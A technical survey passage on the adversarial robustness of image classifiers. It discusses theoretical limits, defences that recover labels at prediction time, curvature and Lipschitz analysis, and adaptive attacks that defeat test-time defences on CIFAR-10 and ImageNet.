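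Bhagoji and colleagues found something similar with 2,000 training pictures from each of two classes. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the classes were so well separated that the minimum error was of little interest. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped converging at radii above 1.5. Reducing the best possible classifier to guessing would take a much larger radius, larger than on MNIST, where training converged at radii up to 3.8. Training therefore fails at radii well below those needed to erase the labels of these particular pictures.

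The column for random labels shows that CIFAR-10 passes the separation test even when the labels are meaningless, so the theorem would also supply a robust classifier for those labels. That classifier would be useless on new pictures. Most of the measured separation on CIFAR-10 arises because any two different photographs tend to differ a lot in at least one pixel.

A finite sample can also miss an overlap. If a trillion equally likely pictures were arranged in pairs of a cat and a dog within 2ε of each other, a sample of 50,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of containing both members of at least one pair. The sample would almost certainly look well separated, yet no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy on the whole distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish robustness on the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs are too rare to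 appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should be possible.

Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test pictures themselves. On CIFAR-10, such a network labelled 99.99% of the attacked test pictures correctly, so an ordinary architecture can represent the required boundary. Learning that boundary from the training pictures alone is much harder. An adversarially trained network labelled about 93% of attacked training pictures correctly but only 44% of attacked test pictures. The best result without test data was 52%, from TRADES with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is how networks learn and generalise, not a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

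### Later objections

The nearest-input rule needs all possible clean inputs, but a defender has only a training set. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) gives a guarantee that needs only the training set. If the nearest training image of the right class is at distance d and the nearest of any other class is at distance d + s, copying the label of the nearest training image is robust to perturbations smaller than s/2. To cover perturbations of size 8/255, s must be greater than 16/255, or about 0.063.

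Few CIFAR-10 pictures are likely to have such a lead. The average distance to the nearest training picture with a different label is 0.479, and randomising the labels lowers it only to 0.476. If pictures were usually much closer to their own class than to others, random labels would lower the average far more. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes the related objection that separation only rules out other classes within a given radius. A picture can pass this check and still be closer to another class than to its own.

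The achievable accuracy also depends on how one assumes the data are distributed between the sampled images. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) replaces each image with a Gaussian distribution centred on it, so that the classes overlap. On CIFAR-10, every classifier then has an error of at least 25% at an ℓ2 radius of 3, six times the usual radius. This bound applies to the smoothed data, and nobody knows how much smoothing is realistic.

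Some pictures may have no certain label even before they are perturbed. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) starts from the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because the same input can occur with different labels. With n classes, the best guess on an uncertain input is wrong with probability at most (n − 1)/n. The share of uncertain inputs is therefore at least n/(n − 1) times the Bayes error, and the paper counts all of them as failures of robustness. With ten classes, a Bayes error of 1% gives a minimum robust error of about 1.1%. This count is stricter than the usual measure, under which a classifier that predicts "cat" throughout the neighbourhood of an input that is a cat nine times out of ten is still right 90% of the time.

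*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) adds that requiring neighbouring inputs to share a label creates further unavoidable errors, because it effectively blurs the distribution over the attack radius. If the classes are more than 2ε apart and every clean label is certain, neither source of error arises. These results therefore show how much error overlap causes, but they don't prove that classes of photographs overlap.

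*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) goes furthest, by considering every possible image and not only photographs. Take images of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per value, and any class that covers at most half of them. At most a share 2e^(−c²/2) of the class can then keep its label under all ℓ2 perturbations of size

c + 2n√h/2^b

For images in CIFAR-10's format, this means that at most 2.2% of the class can be robust at a radius of 3.43, and at most 85% at 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. But nearly all possible images look like static, and photographs are such a tiny fraction that all of them could be robust.

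### What people see in the attacked pictures

The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives more direct evidence about photographs. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that the best network got wrong. A picture counted as valid if one person gave the original label with high confidence, or if any two of the four raters gave it. The other 727, about 7% of the test set, counted as invalid. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions, so difficult originals don't explain the invalid pictures.

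For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Such a picture might also occur as a clean picture of that class, even though it is only ε away from a clean picture of another. The dataset contains no such neighbours, so the separation measurements could not have detected them.

Even this may not lower the achievable accuracy by much. If such pictures hardly ever occur without an attack, a classifier can give them the original label and lose almost no accuracy on clean inputs. Human accuracy has therefore not been proven to be an upper limit for classifiers.

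By the study's criteria, the original label still fits the picture in 1,902 of the network's 2,629 errors (72%), so most of the errors are potentially recoverable. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%.

### Recovery by exhaustive search

If a perturbed input still determines its label, a defender with unlimited computation and a good enough detector could find that label by searching. Tramèr uses such a search to convert a detector robust at ε into a classifier robust at ε/2. If the classifier mislabels some x' within ε/2 of a clean input x, the detector must have given a wrong label within ε of x or rejected x itself. The classifier therefore fails at ε/2 on no more clean inputs than the detector does at ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unattacked inputs, because it copies every label the detector gives.

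The detector's guarantee removes the other recovery methods' problem of choosing a direction, but the method still has to search for a point the detector accepts. For ε = 8/255, the search covers a ball of radius 4/255, where each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take nine values. That makes about 10^2931 pictures. Gradient steps could replace the exhaustive search, but they can get stuck before they reach an accepted point. Tramèr thinks an efficient version of the conversion is implausible, at least by this approach.

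The reverse construction starts from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects x' if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of x' a different label. Suppose the detector accepts an x' that is within ε of x and has the wrong label. The midpoint between x and x' is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier must give it the same wrong label, which contradicts the classifier's robustness at x. The detector also rejects clean inputs that have a differently labelled point within ε/2.

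The overlap limit changes by the same factor of two. If a clean input v with another label lies within ε of x, the attacker can submit v. A detector has to accept v with v's own label, so it can't be robust at both x and v. Tramèr examined an MNIST detector claimed to be robust at an ℓ2 radius of 8.9, which is more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different class. At that radius, an attacker can reduce the detector to chance without knowing how it works.

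Other claims fail when compared with existing classifiers. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. Tramèr's construction would turn it into a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that radius, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Certified results, which cannot overstate robustness in this way, agree much better with the conversion. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

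Claims about recovery don't need this conversion, because a classifier with a recovery step is already a classifier. If a few gradient steps restored 90% of labels against every attack at 8/255, the combined system would far exceed the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached. It would also imply a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 16/255. A weak attack is therefore a more plausible explanation for such a result than a breakthrough.

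Extra computation when the model is used might still produce such a breakthrough, and Tramèr doesn't claim to rule this out. But the available evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, and a proof for one artificial problem shows that robustness requires more examples, regardless of the computation available. A recovery step usually adds computation but no new labelled examples.

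### Stable regions with the wrong label

The predicted label can be stable around the perturbed input x' and still be wrong. If the scores are continuous and one class scores strictly highest at x', it stays highest in some ball around x', whether or not it is the true class. Almost every input therefore has a stable neighbourhood, so having one is no evidence that the label is right. The recovery theorems assume a robust neighbourhood around the clean input, which is a different property from stability around x'.

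As with certificates, only a stable radius above ε rules out an error caused by the attack. When the radius is below ε, the flip-distance rule can sometimes detect tampering, but stability alone doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one with a small margin.

Attackers can look for large regions that the network misclassifies. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduces an algorithm that builds a region around an attacked input and proves that the network misclassifies every point in it. Such regions can contain more than 10^100 points, but even a small region can contain that many, since letting 210 colour values vary by one step in either direction is enough. A defensive perturbation that stays inside the region always fails. The paper presents these regions as a way to make attacks harder to undo, since existing defences can often neutralise a single attacked input.

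Networks can also give the same wrong label consistently without any attack. Cohen and colleagues tested their smoothed classifier on clean ImageNet pictures by taking a vote over 100 noisy copies of each. The classifier abstained when no label clearly won, which happened on 12% of the pictures. It was right on 65% and wrong on 23%, so about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When they repeated the vote with 100,000 copies, essentially all of those wrong labels won again.

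## Whether real networks meet the assumptions

The recovery theorems assume a robust neighbourhood around each clean input, a smooth loss, and steps that keep making progress until the label changes. Researchers have measured all three on trained image classifiers, but mostly to study attacks or training rather than recovery.

### How many clean inputs have a robust neighbourhood

The best evidence comes from RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leading networks on RobustBench as of July 2026, all measured under AutoAttack. The newest network on the list dates from 2024.

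| Dataset and attack radius | Correct without an attack | Correct under AutoAttack | Correct only without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.23% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.68% |

Each failure is a picture that AutoAttack got the network to mislabel. So even on the best networks, at least 24.72% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 37.88% of clean ImageNet pictures lack a robust radius of ε.

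A recovery method can help only with the pictures in the last column. Their robust radius is smaller than ε, so a theorem that assumes a robust radius of at least ε excludes exactly these pictures.

Networks without adversarial training do far worse. In the tests of Hedge Defense, the normally trained network's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, reduced another's accuracy to 0.00% with only ten PGD steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used half the usual radius, 4/255, and their normally trained network still classified only 0.2% of pictures correctly after 20 steps.

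This is awkward for recovery methods, which are attractive partly because they don't require changing the classifier. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 networks on the ℓ∞ list were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. A defender who wants to avoid that loss has to use a network on which almost no clean input has a useful robust radius.

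### Kinks in ReLU networks

Suppose the gradient of the loss jumps by D where the input crosses from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next. Two points on opposite sides of this boundary can be an arbitrarily small distance t apart. The smoothness constant L would have to be at least D/t for every such t, so no finite L exists.

Inside a piece the scores are linear, but the softmax still makes the loss curve. You and Lee prove that the matrix of second derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the scores has norm at most ½. If K₀ is the Lipschitz constant of the score vector, the loss inside a piece is therefore smooth with

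L ≤ ½K₀²

In the one-dimensional example with margin 4z, the two scores could be 2z and −2z. Then K₀² is 8 and the bound gives L = 4, which is the exact value.

The descent lemma can be repaired for steps that cross kinks, at a price. Let L be the constant inside the pieces and D the total size of the gradient's jumps along the step. Following the lemma's proof with these jumps included gives

J(v) ≤ J(u) − η‖∇J(u)‖ · ((1 − Lη/2)‖∇J(u)‖ − D)

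The loss is certain to fall only if the gradient is longer than D/(1 − Lη/2). Shortening the step lowers this threshold, but not below D unless the shorter step also crosses fewer or milder kinks.

Smooth activations avoid the problem. Softplus, for example, replaces max(0, t) with

(1/α) · log(1 + e^(αt))

The softplus function, log(1 + e^(αx))/α, has a second derivative of at most α/4 and approaches ReLU as α grows. A network of linear layers and softplus units has a finite L on the box of possible pixel values, though L may be large. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) used softplus because its training method requires a smooth loss. Under the paper's strongest attack on CIFAR-10, switching from ReLU to softplus raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 46.89% to 49.79% and lowered that of a TRADES network from 50.84%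 to 50.53%.

However, a moderately curved activation is more robust than the smoothest one. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained networks with activations of adjustable curvature on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. For softplus, that range corresponds to an α between 16 and 40, while the ordinary version with α = 1 has a largest second derivative of only 0.25. The pattern held for two architectures and three training methods, with only one training run per setting. A defender therefore has to trade off a small L against high robust accuracy.

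The current RobustBench leaders may be even less smooth than a ReLU network. They all use the technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which inserts an operator before each activation in a trained network. The operator blocks variation in a feature when its value is close to its average over the training set. If the operator replaces values within a set distance of the average with the average itself and leaves other values unchanged, its output jumps at that distance. The network's scores would then be discontinuous, so neither a Lipschitz bound nor a smoothness bound would hold.

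### Curvature before and after adversarial training

The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions, and the largest in absolute value is a local version of L. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated them on CIFAR-10 and SVHN from

(∇J(x + hv) − ∇J(x))/h

for directions v and a finite distance h. The finite distance matters on a ReLU network, where the scores have a Hessian of exactly zero inside each piece and all of their curvature is in the kinks.

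They took a normally trained ResNet-18 and trained it for a few more rounds on pictures attacked with DeepFool. Averaged over 100 test pictures, the curvature dropped sharply. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large. The effect also shows in how much an attacker gains from taking more steps, here on CIFAR-10 at 4/255:

| Network | Accuracy under one-step FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
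|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 56.9% |

After fine-tuning, a single attack step is nearly as effective as 20, so the gradient's direction can't change much within the attack radius. A single step should therefore also work nearly as well as many for a defender who has a good direction. On the original network, the gradient soon changes as the defender moves away from x', so the defender has to keep recomputing it.

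Curvature also affects the robust radius. Let g be the gradient at the clean input, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and c the gap between the loss and log 2. For two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the smallest successful attack has an ℓ2 length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

provided the loss is exactly quadratic near the input. That proviso is important. At z = 1 in the one-dimensional example, the formula gives 1.95, almost twice the true radius, because the curvature increases on the way to the boundary. Replacing ν with the valid constant L = 4 turns the formula into a genuine certificate, but only for a radius of 0.56.

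The gradient tends to point along the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine between the two was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The descent lemma's error term uses the worst-case curvature for the whole step, and a gradient step on the fine-tuned network comes close to that case. The lemma's bound is therefore tighter than it looks, so a defender can't count on much longer steps working.

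To test whether low curvature causes robustness, the same researchers penalised curvature directly instead of training on attacked pictures. A ResNet-18 trained this way was 36.3% accurate under PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training and 0.0% after normal training. Low curvature therefore accounts for much, but perhaps not all, of the benefit of adversarial training.

### From measured curvature to step sizes

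Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from a straight line within the attack radius:

γ = max |J(x + δ) − J(x) − ⟨∇J(x), δ⟩|

where δ ranges over all perturbations of size up to ε. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, γ was around 10 when adversarial training used one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 when it used four or more.

These figures can be turned into limits on the defender's steps. By the descent lemma, γ is at most L∞ε²/2, where L∞ is the smoothness constant that suits sign steps. A sign step of length α is guaranteed to lower the loss only while ‖∇J‖₁ exceeds L∞α/2. Combining the two gives the necessary condition

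ε‖∇J‖₁ > γα/ε

The left-hand side is the drop in loss that the gradient predicts over the whole attack radius. Attackers usually take steps of 2/255, which makes the right-hand side γ/4. The guarantee therefore requires a predicted drop of more than 2.5 when γ = 10, but anything above 0.025 may be enough when γ = 0.1. If the loss on the true label is 1.2, recovering that label takes a drop of about 0.5. A step of ordinary size therefore looks reasonable on a network trained against multi-step attacks, but the theory is unlikely to justify it on the other networks.

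Both thresholds are optimistic because the search for γ may have missed the worst perturbation and covered only the areas around clean training images, not around perturbed inputs. Hedge Defense uses steps of 4/255, which doubles the thresholds. The anti-adversary layer uses steps of 0.15, or about 38/255, so a single step can leave the region where γ was measured.

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) divides the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient, so a steep but nearly linear function counts as having low curvature. This ratio may be the most useful measure of curvature for a step along the gradient. If the ratio is C and the Hessian doesn't grow along the way, a step of length s has a second-order error of at most sC/2 times the predicted change, so the loss falls for any step shorter than 2/C.

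More recent work confirms that training can reduce curvature. You and Lee averaged the largest Hessian eigenvalue over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Training on a quadratic upper bound of the loss generally reduced this average and usually improved robustness too. With ten-step adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.33% to 49.91%, but with one fast training method it fell from 43.34% to 38.48%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) extends curvature regularisation to a vision transformer, but finds that penalising curvature explicitly takes substantially more computation than reducing it indirectly through the learning rate.

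However, an average over images cannot replace the constant in a theorem, because the defender needs an upper bound that holds everywhere the steps may go from a particular x'.

### Why Lipschitz constants are hard to compute

The steepest slope of a ReLU network, its Lipschitz constant, depends on which units are active together, and a network with M units has up to 2^M such combinations. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

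Approximation is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) rules out any close approximation in polynomial time under a standard assumption of complexity theory. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a stronger result for three-layer networks, where approximation within any factor is NP-hard.

Suppose a network outputs zero at the zero input, and we add a final ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new output is always zero, so K = 0. Otherwise, K is above zero. An algorithm that always came within some factor of K could therefore determine whether the original output is ever positive, which is NP-hard.

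These results concern the worst case, and small networks are manageable. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact constants for a network trained on bike-sharing data:

| Region of inputs | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 4.23 | 6 minutes |
| Every input between −1 and 1 | 4.23 | 365 seconds |
| Every input between −0.4 and 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 seconds |
| Every input between −0.2 and 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 seconds |

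Using the smallest region's constant instead of the global one would enlarge a certified radius by only about 17%, as long as the radius stayed within the region. The benefit varies, however, and Hein and Andriushchenko earlier found local constants up to eight times smaller than global ones.

For larger networks, researchers usually bound the Lipschitz constant from above and below. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses gradients at data points for the lower bound and the product of the layers' constants for the upper bound. The gap can be wide. Tsuzuku and colleagues' product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, so tightening the bound would matter much more than making it local.

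Semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, gives tighter upper bounds. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) note in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* that such programs become intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they replace the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) also uses the region around the input, to narrow the range of slopes it considers for each unit. For example, a ReLU that stays active throughout the region has a slope of exactly 1, so the method need not allow for slopes between 0 and 1.

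Even a method designed to give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can fail in practice. In one comparison in *ExLipBaB*, two versions of the semidefinite method LipSDP did not converge, and another returned a value below the true constant, so a certificate based on that value could be false.

A rough calculation shows how a large Lipschitz constant shortens a defender's gradient steps. A perturbation of length 0.07 erased a margin of 10.2 on the ordinary ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined, so the margin's Lipschitz constant is at least 146. For a linear margin with that slope and two classes, L is about 5,300, and a gradient step of size 1/L is at most 0.027 long. A sign step of 2/255 on every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.43 long, about 16 times as long. By contrast, if a network's score vector has Lipschitz constant 1, L is at most ½ inside each linear piece, and a step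 of size 1/L can be up to 2.8 long.

### How close iterative attacks come to a stationary point

An attacker confined to a ball rarely ends where the gradient is zero. The loss may still be rising at the edge, where projection stops the attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, therefore measure convergence with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an ℓ∞ attack that started from x and has reached x_k, it is

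FOSC(x_k) = ε‖∇J(x_k)‖₁ − ⟨x_k − x, ∇J(x_k)⟩

This is the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient at x_k predicts anywhere in the ball. It is never negative, and it is zero if the gradient vanishes or every pixel has already moved as far as allowed in the direction of its gradient.

For pictures produced by ten-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with FOSC between 0 and 0.1, lower FOSC went with higher loss and lower accuracy, so the measure tracks the strength of an attack. But when 20 pictures were followed individually, FOSC approached zero on all of them while the loss levelled off at widely different values. As in the general theory, convergence doesn't determine the loss or the label.

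A defender can also compute FOSC for the loss they minimize, with signs reversed and ε_d in place of ε. In the one-dimensional example, projection stopped a defender with a radius of 0.1 at −0.1, where the label is still wrong. FOSC is zero there because no permitted move lowers the loss, although the gradient has magnitude 2.4.

Ten steps are often too few to converge. Wang and colleagues found that less than 30% of FOSC values were between 0 and 0.1 late in ordinary adversarial training. Once there were enough steps to cross the ball, adding more did little to improve robustness. Crossing it takes 12 steps of size ε/6, since a pixel's perturbation may have to change from −ε to ε. Step size mattered more, and among sizes from ε/8 to ε, training with ε/2 or ε/4 produced the best networks.

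A high FOSC after enough steps suggests a rugged loss. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) shows in a one-dimensional case that a high FOSC means the steps can't all have pointed the same way. Rugged losses can produce gradient masking, where misleading gradients make attacks fail even though the network still has errors. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses FOSC to detect gradient masking and caught 11 of 12 known cases. Misleading gradients could also be a problem for a defender who relies on them.

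### When the classifier is confident in a wrong label

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the chosen label and 0 elsewhere. If the defender chooses the assigned label a and the classifier is nearly certain of it, this difference is close to zero, so the loss is almost flat even when a is wrong and the defender needs to move far away from it.

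In the one-dimensional example, "negative" leads by 4.8 at the attacked positive input −1.2. With a step size of 0.25, increasing the loss for "negative" takes 34 steps to change the label from there, compared with one step from −0.2. A defender who knew the true label and lowered the loss for "positive" would need only two steps from −1.2, because that loss is steep where the classifier is confidently wrong. When the margin is linear, the number of steps needed when increasing the assigned label's loss grows roughly as (e^M)/4, where M is the wrong label's lead. At M = 10.2, it would be about 6,700.

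Saturation mainly shrinks the gradient and does not necessarily distort its direction. FGSM and BIM use only the gradient's signs, so a re-attack based on them still takes full-size steps. DeepFool avoids the problem by using score differences. Qin and colleagues found that attacks on score differences lowered accuracy more than attacks on cross-entropy.

Rounding can still change the signs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the assigned label's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its score leads the others by more than about 17. The computed gradient then omits the term that would lower that label's score and includes only the terms that raise the other labels' scores.

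### Which assumptions a defender can check

The table lists what a defender can find out from x' and the network alone.

| Assumption | Can the defender check it? | Does it usually hold? | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean input has a robust radius of at least ε | Only if x' has a certificate larger than 2ε and the clean label was correct | For at most 75% of CIFAR-10 and 62% of ImageNet pictures on the best networks, and almost none on ordinary ones | Attacks can change the label, so there is something to recover |
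| A correctly labelled point lies within ε_d of x' | No, unless the defender knows ε and the clean label was correct | Yes, if ε_d ≥ ε and the clean label was correct | No defensive perturbation can succeed |
| The loss is smooth with a known L | Only with smooth activations, and then usually through loose bounds | Not on ReLU networks, though adversarial training reduces curvature | No step size is certain to lower the loss |
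| The network has a known Lipschitz constant K | An upper bound is often easy to compute, the exact value only on small networks | Many networks have one, but simple bounds can be tens of times too high | Certificates become tiny or disappear |
| The loss has no plateau before the label changes | Only along the path taken, for the loss the defender follows | Unproven for deep networks, and nearly false for a confident assigned label | The steps stall at a wrong label |
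| The steps converge | Yes, with FOSC | Often only roughly after ten steps | The answer may depend on when the defender stops |
| The steps lower the true-label loss | No, this requires y | It depends on the method and the attack | The steps can strengthen a wrong label or spoil a correct one |

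## Whether recovery survives an attacker who knows about it

The recovery theorems describe what the defender's steps do to a given perturbed input x'. An attacker who knows the defence can search for an x' whose label is wrong after those steps, whether or not it was wrong before them.

### What the whole pipeline must do

Let f be the classifier, and let R(x') be the point that the recovery step produces from x'. Recovery works at a clean input x against every attacker with radius ε if

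f(R(x + δ)) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is ordinary robustness at x, but of the recovery step and classifier together. Most experiments with recovery methods checked only one δ per picture, found by attacking f alone.

The one-dimensional example with margin 4z shows how much a test against the original attack can miss. A single step of size 0.25 up the assigned-label loss passes this test because it corrects the attacked positive input at −0.2. But the step also flips correct labels close to the boundary, which cuts the robust radius of the clean input at z = 1 from 1 to 0.74. An attacker limited to a change of 0.8 could not fool the undefended classifier. With the defense in place, the attacker can move the input to 0.2, and the defender's step then takes it to −0.11, where it gets the wrong label.

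The general step count has the same gap. It relies on the defender's direction having a cosine of at least c with the direction of steepest descent of the true-label loss. To cover an informed attacker, c has to be the smallest cosine over all paths that start within ε of x. In the example, the cosine is 1 at −0.2 and −1 at 0.2, so no positive c works.

Some theorems do meet the full requirement. In the one-dimensional model behind Hedge Defense, every input the attacker can produce stays on the correct side of zero, and the defender then moves it 0.5 further from zero, so the label is correct whichever input the attacker picks. But this relies on the strong assumption that the model's slopes reveal the true label everywhere. The theorem of Rottmann and colleagues doesn't meet the requirement, since it covers only attackers who converge to the base classifier's boundary.

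If the recovery step is random, the attacker knows how the defender will draw the random numbers but not which ones will come up. The pipeline's worst-case accuracy at x is then

min over δ of P(f(R(x + δ, ω)) = y)

where ω is the random draw. The attacker has to choose one δ before the draw and can't adjust it afterwards.

### Whether the defender has the last move

In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) argue that a defence that adapts to each input has an advantage because it acts after the attacker. Their method, dent, adjusts the scale and shift parameters in the network's normalisation layers while the classifier is in use, to lower the entropy of its predictions, −Σ p_k log p_k, on each batch of inputs. It can also blur the inputs by an amount learned in the same way. Like the anti-adversary layer, dent makes the classifier more confident without any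 information about whether the label is right.

On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, dent raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74.7%. A version with separate parameters for each picture reached 82.3%.

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks designed for dent. In one, the attacker computed the perturbations on the unchanged network, then submitted only the perturbed images. Dent raised accuracy on these images from 42.0% to 50.0% for an adversarially trained network, and from 11.6% to 82.5% for an ordinary network attacked at 1.5/255. But when the attack ran against the ordinary network with dent switched on, accuracy was only 21.2%, so the first attack had missed most of the errors an attacker could cause.

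Updating the network after the attacker submits an input helps only if the update depends on something the attacker couldn't predict. Otherwise, an attacker who knows the update rule can work out the update for any input before submitting it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a game. The attacker, who knows the training data, the original network and the update rule, chooses a perturbed batch, and the defender then updates the network on that batch. Only the random numbers drawn during the update are hidden from the attacker.

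Finding the best batch is still difficult, because each change to the batch also changes the network it has to fool. Chen and colleagues first tried alternating between attacking the latest network and updating it on the resulting batch. This attack was weak, because a batch that fools one network may not fool the network that results from updating on it. Their stronger attack looks for a single batch that fools a set of networks that the defence might produce from similar batches. It cut dent's improvement over adversarial training from more than 20 percentage points to less than 3. When the attacker could also collect test pictures and choose their order, the attack broke dent completely.

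Chen and colleagues did find one promising use of private randomness. Repeating adversarial training on each new test batch, with fresh random numbers, made the network significantly more robust against all the attacks they tried. This takes far more computation than a few gradient steps, and the measured robustness is still only an upper bound.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack on the pipeline needs the gradient of the final loss with respect to the submitted picture. Suppose the defence starts at u₀ = x' and takes T gradient steps of size η down some loss Q. By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient is

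(I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) … (I − ηH_{T−1}) ∇J(u_T)

where I is the identity matrix and H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of Q at the k-th point. If every factor doubles the gradient in some direction, 20 steps multiply it by about a million. If every factor halves it, they divide it by about a million. Either way, the attack can fail on a pipeline with plenty of errors.

Sign steps cause a different problem. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so every factor becomes the identity and the gradient is just ∇J(u_T). Wu and colleagues therefore lost almost nothing by leaving out second derivatives when they attacked Hedge Defense, but even the exact gradient contains no information about how a change to x' would reverse the defender's steps by crossing a jump.

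Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted such difficulties into three kinds and described a way around each:

| Cause | Problem for the attacker | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-differentiable operations or numerical instability | The gradient is missing or wrong | Run the defence as usual, but differentiate a smooth approximation of it |
| Random choices during prediction | A gradient from one draw is unreliable | Average the gradient over many draws |
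| Long optimisation loops | The gradient explodes or vanishes | Change variables so that the attack searches only among points that the loop leaves unchanged |

The first remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence changes a picture only slightly, the attacker can treat the defence as the identity function when computing the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, all presented as resistant to attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on one of these effects. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Two of the seven used generative models to clean up the input, much as recovery methods do. Under attack, one had 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other had 55% on MNIST.

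Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because the defense obscures the gradients, even though the model is still vulnerable. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or attacks that don't use gradients may beat those that do. Increasing the attack radius may not increase the success rate, and an attack with no limit on its radius may still leave some pictures correctly classified.

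An attack can also reach an error and then move past it to a point where the label is correct. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker with ε = 1.2 might start at z = 1 and move left in steps of 0.3. The pipeline's label is wrong at 0.1 but correct at the next step, −0.2. The gradient still points left there, so projection keeps the attack at −0.2. An evaluation that checks only the last point would record a successful defence.

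Testing a defence against an adaptive attack does not guarantee a reliable result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvents 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks.

### The re-evaluation of 2022

In 2022, Croce and colleagues tested a range of defences that optimise while the classifier is in use, including Hedge Defense, the contrastive defence of Mao and colleagues, and the anti-adversary layer, against attackers who know about the defence. None made the network significantly more robust than it was without the defence. Some weakened it while also increasing the computation needed for each prediction.

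Of the three, the anti-adversary layer had the largest claimed gain, about 19 percentage points under AutoAttack, but that gain disappeared under the label-only attack.

Hedge Defense and the contrastive defence produced smaller gains to begin with. In their developers' own tests, under the most damaging standard attack, they raised the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 networks by only about 2.5 and 2.3 percentage points respectively. A slightly stronger attack could remove gains of this size.

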